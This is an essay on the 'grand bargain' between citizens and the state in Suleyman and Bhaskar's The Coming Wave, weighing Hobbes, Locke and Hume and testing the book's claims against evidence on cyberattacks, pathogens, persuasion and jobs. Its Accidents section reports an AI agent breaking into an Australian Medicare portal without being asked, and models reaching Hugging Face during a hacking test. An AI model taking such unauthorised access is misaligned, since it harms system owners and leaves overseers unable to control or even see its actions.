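# The Nation-State's Grand Bargain in Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave

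## What citizens give the state and what they expect in return

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, is about how artificial intelligence and synthetic biology may affect political order. Its main political idea is the "grand bargain", in which citizens let the state hold a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that the new technologies will make it harder for states to provide these, just when the world most needs capable states to control those technologies.

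Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, stayed on after Google bought it in 2014, and left Google in 2022 to start Inflection AI. By the time of the 2025 paperback he was chief executive of Microsoft AI. Bhaskar is a writer and publisher based in Britain. The book is written in the first person, in Suleyman's voice. He is warning about a technology he has spent his career building, and he admits to a bias about how much it matters.

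### The wave and its containment

Suleyman and Bhaskar use "the coming wave" to mean a cluster of technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology (the design or redesign of organisms). The cluster also includes robotics and quantum computing, which are less central. They claim that almost every important technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread far beyond its inventors' control. They call this proliferation, and they think four features of the new technologies will make it unusually hard to manage.

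Asymmetry means that a small actor can have a very large effect. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Suleyman spoke of "state-like powers" passing to small groups and perhaps to individuals. Hyper-evolution means that the technologies improve so quickly that institutions have little time to adapt. Omni-use extends the idea of dual use to general-purpose systems, which have so many applications that a regulator cannot remove the harmful ones by banning a product. Autonomy means that systems act with less and less human direction. In 2023 Suleyman thought this danger was perhaps a decade off and considered deliberate misuse by people more pressing.

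Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, give an older example of how such features affect politics. The transistor led to pocket computers, which together with the internet led to social media. People who organised through social media helped set off the Arab Spring, which nobody working on transistors in the 1940s could have planned for.

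*The Coming Wave* proposes containment as the answer to proliferation and defines it as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially even close down technologies. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), reprinted by the publisher, extends this to every stage of development and deployment and, in some circumstances, to preventing a technology from spreading at all. Containment therefore demands more than ordinary product regulation, which assumes that a product exists and that people will use it. Suleyman describes it as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms. The book's political argument about the state comes between the first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible", and the thirteenth, "Containment Must Be Possible".

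### The terms of the bargain

According to Suleyman and Bhaskar's glossary, citizens give the state "a monopoly over the right to use force". They give up the claim to use force lawfully on their own judgment, except where the state allows it, as in self-defence. Criminals in every state still use force, but they have no right to do so.

This is close to the definition that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation". For Weber, a state is a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a given territory. Other people and bodies may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber defined the state by its means because he found that nearly every task had been taken on by some political body, and that no task had always been exclusive to such bodies. A state that provides no schools or clinics is therefore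 still a state. Suleyman and Bhaskar add ends to Weber's means, so a state can meet his definition and still fail at the bargain.

Those ends are order and public services, "including by harnessing new technologies while minimizing the harmful side effects". The clause about technology connects an old idea about government to the book's subject. Suleyman argues that makers lose control of their inventions once they are in the world. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and the makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer. The harm often falls on people who never bought the product, so dealing with it requires someone with authority over makers, users and bystanders.

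Suleyman and Bhaskar hold that technologically stagnant societies are unstable and prone to collapse, so a government that simply banned the new technologies would also be failing its citizens under this clause, since they expect the medicines and the growth. Their "dilemma", the claim that both pursuing the technologies and forgoing them may end in catastrophe or dystopia, is already present in this line of the glossary, because the state has promised two things that conflict.

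The definition is looser than the word "bargain" suggests. It includes citizens' expectations but no penalty for a state that fails to meet them, no procedure for deciding whether it has failed, and no limit on how it may use its monopoly.

The bargain matters to the rest of the book because containing technology and keeping states strong depend on each other. Suleyman and Bhaskar call the nation-state the foundation of the present political order and the most important actor in the containment of technologies. Their argument is mainly about the state and depends little on shared national identity. They also think an uncontained wave will weaken states that are already in trouble, through new forms of violence, misinformation, lost jobs and catastrophic accidents. Weaker states would then contain less of the wave, which would weaken them further.

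The argument is logical, but it describes a feedback loop, and some feedback loops level off. Suppose a shock reduces a state's capacity, and each unit of lost capacity lets through enough further harm to remove another *k* units. If *k* is below 1, the total loss is the initial loss multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*). At *k* = 0.5, the state loses twice the initial amount and then steadies. If *k* is 1 or more, the decline continues without limit. Suleyman and Bhaskar's opening chapter gives reasons to think that *k* is greater than zero, but it offers no way to tell whether *k* is below 1, and therefore whether the state would steady or keep declining.

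### Hobbes's argument

The idea that people accept being ruled because they want to be safe comes mostly from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) was shaped by the English Civil War. Hobbes named the book after the sea monster in the Book of Job, which he used as an image of a state powerful enough to frighten everyone into obedience.

Hobbes begins, in chapter 13, with people who are roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Two people become enemies when they want something only one can have. Each knows that the other may strike, so each has a reason to strike first. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days when nobody fights, because he defines war as a known readiness to fight with no assurance to the contrary. Farming, building and trade decline because nobody invests in a harvest that a stranger can take.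 There is also no law, because for Hobbes law requires a common power to make it.

Chapter 14 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* restates the problem in terms of rights. In a condition of war, people may use whatever helps them preserve their own lives, so everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". As long as everyone keeps this unlimited right, nobody is secure, however strong. Hobbes therefore thinks it sensible for each person to give it up, provided that the others do the same.

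A promise to disarm is not enough, because anyone who disarms first is at the mercy of those who remain armed. At the start of chapter 17, Hobbes explains that people accept restraint to preserve themselves and live more contentedly, but their passions pull them the other way when no visible power keeps them in awe. He therefore writes that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". A covenant is a promise about future conduct, and people make it binding by also creating a power that can enforce it. They all agree with one another to submit to one person or assembly, which then has enough force to hold them to the agreement.

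The ruler promises nothing in return, a position Hobbes defends at length in chapter 18. If the ruler held power on conditions, someone would have to decide whether the ruler had broken them. When the ruler and some subjects disagreed, there would be "no Judge to decide the controversie", so the dispute would be settled by force, returning them to the war the covenant was supposed to end. Hobbes says that people who believe a monarch receives power on condition fail to understand that covenants have no force without public power behind them. He also holds that conquest can create a commonwealth, and that the ruler's rights are then exactly the same.

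Even so, Hobbes says in chapter 21 that subjects must obey the sovereign as long as he has the power to protect them, "and no longer", because nobody can sign away the right to protect themselves when no one else can do it. "The end of Obedience is Protection", he writes, and when protection stops, people may look for it elsewhere.

### Whether the bargain is Hobbesian

Calling the grand bargain Hobbesian is an interpretation, since Suleyman and Bhaskar don't mention Hobbes in either the glossary, where they define the bargain, or the first chapter, where they lay out their argument. They also differ from Hobbes on the point he cared about most. Their bargain is between citizens and the state, and each gives something to get something, whereas Hobbes's covenant is only among the subjects. Hobbes thought the sovereign should look after the people's safety, and even their comfort, but was answerable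 for this to God, not to them. In *The return of Leviathan*, an extract from his book *The New Leviathans*, John Gray describes Hobbes's remedy as submission to "unlimited government", whereas Suleyman wants to preserve the safeguards of the democratic nation-state.

John Locke is the closer precursor of the grand bargain. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), people agree to form a community, which then entrusts power to a government to protect their lives, liberties and possessions. Rulers who act against that trust forfeit their power, and the people may place it in new hands. To Hobbes's question of who is to judge, Locke replied that the people shall judge. Even this is not quite a bargain, because a trustee owes duties to the beneficiary without making a deal with him. But Locke did supply the idea that a state owes its citizens something and can lose its authority by not providing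 it.

Still, Suleyman and Bhaskar are much closer to Hobbes when they describe how the bargain might fail than when they describe the bargain itself. Locke worried about rulers who break faith, but the shocks in *The Coming Wave* could bring down even an honest government that is doing its best, because it can no longer protect anyone. Hobbes covers that case in chapter 21 of *Leviathan*. Asymmetry brings the two books closer still. Hobbes's war starts from a rough equality in the power to kill, and his remedy works because the Leviathan is far more powerful than anyone else. A technology that gave small groups state-like powers would bring back some of that equality, even with the state still standing.

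If a government keeps the peace but runs bad hospitals, its citizens have no grievance on Hobbes's account, but they do on Suleyman and Bhaskar's, because public services are part of what they expected. Evidence that people are dissatisfied with government is therefore relevant to the grand bargain, but it does not show that the state has lost the ability to protect them. Anyone who says the bargain is breaking down should specify whether they mean that citizens are dissatisfied or that the state can no longer protect them.

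### The danger from the protector

Locke's complaint about Hobbes also applies to the glossary's version of the bargain. A monopoly on force protects people from one another but exposes them to whoever controls it. Locke wrote that people who leave the state of nature by submitting to an absolute ruler take care to avoid the mischief of polecats and foxes but think it safety "to be devoured by lions". He argued that one man with a hundred thousand others at his command is a worse threat than a hundred thousand separate men.

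In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) treat this as the central problem of political history. They accept much of Hobbes's argument, citing Steven Pinker's figures for 27 stateless societies in which violence killed more than 500 people per 100,000 each year. The homicide rate is about 5 per 100,000 in the United States and 1 or less in much of Western and Northern Europe. At a rate of 500, a person has a better than one-in-five chance of dying violently over fifty years.

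But Acemoglu and Robinson think Hobbes made two mistakes. The first was to assume that people without a state must live in war. Among the Akan of West Africa, in what is now Ghana, a British administrator reported in the 1850s that the paths were as safe for merchandise as the best roads in Europe. Shared customs kept the peace, but they also kept people subordinate. Anyone without a powerful kin group or master risked capture by slavers, and being protected meant accepting a kind of servitude. Hobbes's second mistake was to suppose that any sufficiently strong state would do. Their counter-example comes from the journalist Yang Jisheng's history of the Chinese famine. In 1959 the Huaidian commune brought in 5.955 million kilos of grain, which was not an unusually poor harvest. The Communist Party had decided to collect 6 million, and the state used its power to take the food. Within ten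 months 12,134 people were dead, a third of the population.

Their alternative is the "shackled Leviathan", a state strong enough to enforce laws, control violence and provide services, but kept in check by an assertive and well-organised society. The shackles are elections, courts and oversight, but above all people who will complain, demonstrate and vote a government out. In their view, a constitution that nobody is prepared to defend has little value. A critical review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that on their theory a society stays in the corridor only if the state's power keeps growing to meet popular demands and society's power keeps growing to restrain the state.

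Suleyman borrowed the phrase in the interview with Wiblin. Such a state, he said, is good at holding back "the chaotic emergence of bad power", and its redistribution helps a society stay peaceful and prosperous. This moves the emphasis from constraints on the state, which Acemoglu and Robinson meant by the shackles, to constraints imposed by the state. In the same conversation he called the proliferation of power the primary threat to the nation-state, but described the authoritarian misuse of centralised power as "equally bad". Yet the bargain in his glossary has no term that deals with this misuse. If the bargain is to describe a state worth defending, it must include limits on the state's monopoly, and a plan to strengthen the state for the sake of containment needs a matching plan for the society that is supposed to restrain it.

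Suleyman also told Wiblin why the book emphasizes the state so heavily. Talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off, he said, but national security officials listened when he spoke of misuse, bad actors and threats to the nation-state, so he tried to frame the book in those terms. This suggests that the bargain is partly a way of presenting the risks to readers who already care about political stability, and that it may not have been intended as a full theory of the state, though that doesn't make the argument insincere or wrong.

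### Whether anyone agreed to it

No one alive today has signed such a bargain. David Hume argued in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract" that almost every government whose history we know began in conquest or usurpation, without even a pretence of asking the people. Locke had suggested that people consent tacitly by living in a country and using its roads. Hume thought it absurd to say this of a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages, because he can't realistically leave. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

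The sociologist Charles Tilly went further in his 1985 essay "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime". He argued that the rulers who built the European states often acted much like racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. These rulers fought wars to defeat their rivals, and they built tax offices, courts and armies to extract the money and men they needed from the population. Much of the danger they offered protection against came from their own wars. Tilly thought this account fitted the European record far better than the idea of a social contract did. Rana Dasgupta takes a similar view of the nation-state's origins in his recent book *After Nations*. *The strange death of the nation state*, a review of the book in Engelsberg Ideas, quotes his description of the nation-state as a form that "arose from the competition between European states".

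As a historical objection, this is hard to answer, but Tilly's own account allows for a bargain that came late. Rulers who needed taxes and soldiers met resistance, and they gained cooperation by granting concessions such as courts and representative assemblies. On that reading, citizens won their side of the deal bit by bit, long after rulers had established a monopoly on force. Acemoglu and Robinson say much the same about liberty, which they think people have usually had to take for themselves.

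Philosophers have a different reply, that the contract never needed to be an event. Immanuel Kant argued in 1793 that the original contract is an idea of reason for testing laws, and that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly have agreed to it. (He did not think that failing the test gave anyone a right to rebel.) Read this way, the grand bargain is a test of whether a state gives its people good enough reason to accept its monopoly on force, and a state can pass or fail whether it began in conquest or with a vote. The weakness of this reply is that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that it is not a pale form of an actual contract but no contract at all. We can use the test to judge whether a state deserves obedience, but not to predict whether people will go on obeying it.

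Suleyman and Bhaskar need an answer to that second question, because their circle is a claim about what will happen to states. Hume provides one in "Of the First Principles of Government". He noted that the governed always outnumber their governors, so rulers have only opinion to support them, and part of that opinion is a sense of the general advantage people get from having a government. On this view, the bargain can hold without citizens ever having agreed to a contract, as long as enough of them keep believing that the state protects them better than the alternatives would.

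## How AI and biotechnology could undermine the state's promise of security

Suleyman and Bhaskar think that nation-states were already brittle before the coming wave. In September 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from about three-quarters in 1958. Suleyman and Bhaskar use the term "fragility amplifiers" for the uses and effects of the new technologies that would weaken such states further. Their tenth chapter covers five: cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, accidents, misinformation and job loss.

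### Why cheaper power is a problem for the state

Suleyman and Bhaskar expect AI, robotics and synthetic biology to make it cheap to do things, as the internet made it cheap to broadcast information. An aircraft carrier or a nuclear power plant takes so much money and labour that few organisations can build one, and a government can monitor those few. If a powerful tool costs little and needs little training, far more people can attempt what only states could do before. Most will have ordinary reasons, but a few will want to cause harm and others will make mistakes, and both groups grow as the total grows. The state has promised to prevent that harm, so each failure gives people a reason to distrust it, and those who already distrust their government will stop cooperating after fewer failures.

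Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum made much of this argument in *The Future of Violence* (2015). They wrote that networked computers, biotechnology and drones let individuals threaten people anywhere, and that the same technologies spread the means of defence, so states would have to share the work of security with companies and citizens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One kind of black ball would be a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make, since somebody in a large population will probably want to use it. Bostrom asked whether civilisation would survive, whereas Suleyman and Bhaskar also worry about lesser disasters that discredit governments.

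### A worked example

A calculation not found in *The Coming Wave* illustrates why the number of people or groups able to cause a disaster matters so much. Suppose that *N* of them could do so, and that each has a probability *p* of causing one in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *p*, the yearly chance that any one capable actor causes a disaster, is 1 in 10,000. With ten such actors, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 0.1%. With 10,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. If defences stop 99% of attempts, *p* falls to 1 in a million and the yearly chance with 100,000 actors drops to about 10%, but that yearly risk still adds up to roughly 63% over ten years.

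The result depends heavily on *p* staying the same as *N* grows. People who acquire a capability later may be less skilled than those who had it first, or more reckless. If *p* fell in proportion to the rise in *N*, the overall risk would hardly change. The formula also counts disasters without accounting for their severity, and a state that could survive several billion-dollar cyberattacks might not survive one engineered pandemic.

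It is also doubtful that disasters are independent. Attackers copy one another, so disasters cluster into fewer, worse years. Defences can also fail together. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many sectors of the world economy rely on the same critical technology products, which concentrates risk in an unknown number of failure points. If the 99% defence in the example had a 5% chance each year of failing completely, the yearly risk would be about 14% instead of 10%.

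### How quickly capabilities spread

The number of capable actors depends partly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that releases such a model can't take it back or see what people do with it. In 2023 Suleyman told Wiblin that he was "pretty confident" open source would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least the next five years. He thought the open models released by then had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe, but he worried about models several generations on.

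The gap is now measured in months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The full gap is larger because AI companies have stronger models they have not released, but Suleyman's forecast was still much too long.

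His mistake makes the warning more urgent. If the lag Epoch AI reports holds, a hacking ability that a company restricts in April will appear in downloadable models by about November. Governments and software makers would have until then to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit.

### Cyberattacks

The chapter opens with WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, locking files and demanding payment. It used a tool that the US National Security Agency had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. The agency had kept the flaw secret for its own use, but a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

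WannaCry also shows that defence can be cheap. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but the affected hospitals had not installed it. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher, halted the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. Suleyman and Bhaskar fear a successor that has no such off switch and rewrites itself as it meets new defences.

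AI has moved some way towards this. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was very good at hacking. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a software flaw, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

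Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities is at least partly good news for defenders, since it coincided with a programme for companies to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

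In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute's researchers could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems.

Attackers are now using AI on a large scale. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed this rise since September. The agency says attacks have become cheaper largely because attackers can combine free hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. An NCSC technology chief expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In *Cyber chief*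 (2026), the agency warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

However, the NCSC also found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Proliferation is happening much as Suleyman and Bhaskar predicted, but so far it mainly harms those who neglect such practice, a problem the state can do something about if it is willing to spend the money.

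### Weapons and pathogens

On 27 November 2020, a machine gun mounted on a parked pickup truck killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that an Israeli operative had fired it from another country over a satellite link, with software correcting for the 1.6-second delay. Suleyman and Bhaskar treat the killing as a preview of cheap robotic violence. But it took a skilled intelligence service many months to smuggle about a tonne of equipment into Iran in pieces, so the episode is better evidence of the threat to states from other states than from small groups.

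Cheap drones fit the argument better. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 of them in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked strategic bombers at several air bases. The attacker was again a state, but it used inexpensive equipment against a much larger power. In August 2025, at least 12 police officers died in Colombia when, by the government's account, a guerrilla faction used a drone to attack their helicopter. Human pilots still do most of the flying in such attacks, so cheap precision weapons have spread further than autonomous ones.

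The largest claims concern biology. Suleyman describes a seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic at which a professor explained that a DNA synthesiser costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people" and needs only the motivation.

Hong and colleagues tested part of that claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not significant. The low completion rates in both groups show that beginners lack more than motivation.

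So few participants finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The results are also less reassuring about trained biologists, who might gain more from the help, and about later models, because the participants were not trained biologists and used models from mid-2025.

### Accidents

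Suleyman and Bhaskar think disasters can happen without malicious intent. Their main examples are laboratory leaks, and they also discuss the danger of research that makes pathogens more transmissible in order to prepare for them. In 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through leaking drains at Pirbright, a British research site, and infected nearby farms. Governments ran or licensed both sites, so neither accident was a case of proliferation. But if accidents happen even under supervision, a larger number of less careful laboratories would presumably have more of them.

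AI agents have since caused a different kind of accident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs one from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June 2026 and retrieved both public and non-public files.

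The damage was small. ABC News, in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), reported that the portal held aggregate data and that the government believed no personal information had been accessed. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the breach to scaling a fence that was not particularly high, and said nobody had asked the agent to do it. He called it the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the government's systems.

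The delay in discovering the breach is more worrying for a state that promises security. No Australian agency knew about it for almost three months. OpenAI identified the breach in August and emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher who considered the delay the main lesson, since even a very well-resourced AI company had not seen what its own agent was doing.

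The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had already described another case, in which OpenAI models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, while taking a test of their hacking ability. Suleyman had put the autonomy problem about a decade away, but minor versions of it arrived within three years.

### Misinformation

Suleyman fears that convincing fakes will become so cheap to make that people no longer trust anything they see or hear, and that propagandists will be able to tailor messages to each person. Recent experiments have mostly tested persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

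Covert AI persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without saying that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.

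A one-point shift could still decide a close election if it occurred across the whole electorate and the other side did nothing similar. But a large effect apparently requires people to give the argument their attention, which makes secret mass manipulation harder than the book implies. Neither experiment tested whether fakes destroy trust in real evidence, so that part of the claim remains conjecture.

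### Jobs

Mass unemployment would increase the number of people who need state support and reduce the taxes that pay for it. Income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue in the rich countries of the OECD. Suleyman recalls warning a room of technology executives that AI would replace intellectual work and that "the pitchforks are coming". The executives asked why economic indicators showed no sign of it.

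In early 2026 there was still little sign that AI was reducing employment. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in those occupations (*Labor market impacts of AI*, 2026). Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

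A reduction of 0.7% would hurt those affected but would not bankrupt a government. However, both studies predate the more capable agents that companies released later in the year, and executives may be no better at forecasting AI than Suleyman was.

### Whether states can absorb the shocks

Suleyman and Bhaskar expect some readers to object that "systems for coping with crises and change are actually quite robust". They first respond by diagnosing "pessimism aversion", a tendency, particularly among elites, to dismiss stories that seem too negative. This may explain why some people object, but it doesn't answer the objection. Hospitals did recover from WannaCry, and AI that exploits flaws also helps defenders find them. Better defence alone also cut the yearly risk in the worked example from near certainty to about 10%.

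Their better reply is that the shocks may overlap. survival8's *Fragility Amplifiers (Ch10)* (2026), a blog summary of the chapter, explains that all five share a cause, the falling cost of power, so they won't necessarily arrive one at a time. Emergencies draw on the same money, skilled staff and public patience, so a government that could handle ten crises in ten years might fail if three came in a month. In the feedback loop between weak states and uncontained technology, overlap would raise *k*, the further loss that each unit of lost capacity allows.

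Ireland went through a modest version of this in May 2021, when criminals encrypted most of the national health service's computer systems in the middle of the pandemic. Staff went back to pen and paper, the army helped, and full recovery took about four months, but the vaccination programme continued and the Irish state was never in danger. Ireland was partly lucky, because the attackers handed over the decryption key without payment after a few days. Suleyman and Bhaskar also have more than two overlapping shocks in mind, but the case counts against the idea that any overlap is enough to break a state.

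The evidence that people and machines can do more damage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that states are losing authority as a result. If obedience lasts only as long as protection does, as Hobbes thought, we would expect people to withhold taxes or seek protection from someone else when the state fails to protect them. This does happen, and the International Committee of the Red Cross estimated in 2025 that about 200 million people lived in areas that armed groups controlled or contested. But civil wars and weak governments account for most of that, and AI for very little. American trust in government also fell furthest between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, long before any of these technologies.

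The Australian government had failed to protect its own website, but it still had authority over OpenAI. It closed the portal, set up a taskforce and opened an inquiry into whether the company could face criminal charges. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to the prime minister by phone, and its staff briefed officials on what the agent had done.

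## What could follow if the bargain fails

Australia's government kept its authority after the Medicare breach. Suleyman and Bhaskar are more concerned with states that might lose theirs. In chapter 9, they describe "zombie" governments, which still hold elections while their services decay, and states that use new technologies to control people more completely than any past dictatorship could. In chapter 11, they add small groups that can manage without a state and companies that take over some of the state's work.

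### How cheap power both spreads and concentrates

The eleventh chapter opens with the stirrup. According to survival8's summary, *The Future of Nations (Ch11)* (2026), the chapter describes how stirrups made charges by mounted knights devastating, rulers took land to support the knights, and feudalism grew out of this. The historian Lynn White made this case in 1962. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked it a year later as technical determinism, and many medievalists now doubt that the stirrup mattered so much.

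The chapter's main claim, which does not depend on the stirrup example, is that the new technologies will disperse and concentrate power at the same time, as the internet did. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that social media "created a few giants and a million tribes". AI could have a similar effect because models are cheap to run but the best ones are very expensive to train.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose an individual has 1 unit of capability, a state has 1,000, and blacking out a city takes 5. If a new technology multiplies everyone's capability by ten, the state has 10,000 units. It is still a thousand times stronger than the individual and can tax and punish them as easily as before, but the individual now has 10 units and can black out a city. If large organisations gain more than individuals do, the state's lead grows and the danger from individuals remains.

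### Small groups that live outside the state

Suleyman and Bhaskar's example of dispersed power is Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that has its own army, sits in parliament and runs schools and hospitals. They imagine a "Hezbollahization" of the world, in which cheap solar power, AI tutors, robots and gene editing let communities keep their living standards without a national government. In the extreme case, "turbo-balkanization", people stop paying taxes to a state they no longer need. They admit this is speculation.

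Hezbollah is a poor example of self-sufficiency, because it grew with the help of other states. According to Manara Magazine (2026), after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, Syria let Iran send 1,500 Revolutionary Guards to the Bekaa Valley, and Iranian and Lebanese leaders set up a committee to coordinate the Islamist fighters. Iran then funded and armed the movement for decades. In 2024, Israel killed much of Hezbollah's leadership, and the Syrian government, which had let Iranian weapons through, collapsed. *Whither Hezbollah?* (Cohen, 2026) describes the movement's crisis as ideological, operational and logistical.

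A community that used AI to run its own schools and factories would also depend on outsiders for chips. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print nearly all of the most advanced chips, and governments already restrict where it can sell those machines. Hezbollah shows that people will accept services and protection from an armed group when the state provides too little of either. But Lebanon's civil war began in 1975, so the state was weak before Hezbollah existed.

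### Companies that govern

The book uses the East India Company as its precedent for a company with the powers of a state. English merchants founded it in 1600 under a royal charter. It won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it commanded about 200,000 soldiers. Suleyman and Bhaskar think the companies with the best models, data and computers could pull far ahead of everyone else. If such companies also provided education, digital money and ways to settle disputes, the state's remaining role would be unclear.

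The state that chartered the East India Company eventually took over from it. In 1773, Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million to save it from bankruptcy and began to regulate it. The Crown took the Company's territories 85 years later, in 1858. The people of Bengal had no say in the process. A famine there in 1770 may have killed millions while the Company went on collecting taxes.

In "The AI Power Paradox", a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that AI companies were becoming geopolitical actors. Writing about the essay for GZERO Media, which he founded, Bremmer calls this a "technopolar" arrangement, in which technology companies are effectively sovereign over the rules of their digital domains. He expects businesses and individual technologists to shape AI's future more than governments do. He and Suleyman proposed governing AI somewhat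 like global finance, with an expert panel to establish the facts, an arms-control arrangement between governments, and a board to manage disruption. Companies would take part because governments could not regulate AI without them.

A recent discovery in cryptography tests how independent these companies are. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the public was in no immediate danger and that the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

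This partly supports Bremmer and Suleyman. Intelligence agencies used to be the most likely to hold such a secret. In the WannaCry case, a state agency hid a flaw from a company, but here two companies found the weaknesses and told the state. The companies cite no law that required them to do so. They also mention consulting only the US government, although people in every country use the internet.

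But the companies did not act like sovereigns, since they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. The government announced first, on 2 December, and eight companies endorsed its guidance that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

A precedent dates from the 1970s, when IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the National Security Agency, they kept quiet about it for some twenty years, and IBM never became a rival to the United States.

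In August 2026 more than 100 of the companies also warned the public directly, saying in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Governments evidently depend on these companies for knowledge, but in the cryptography case the companies used it to help the state.

### States that can watch everyone

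China is the book's main example of how the same technologies could strengthen a state. Chinese authorities combine cameras, facial recognition and large databases to monitor people and predict trouble. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed an app that police used in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. The app flagged people for investigation for reasons such as using too much electricity or not using their front door.

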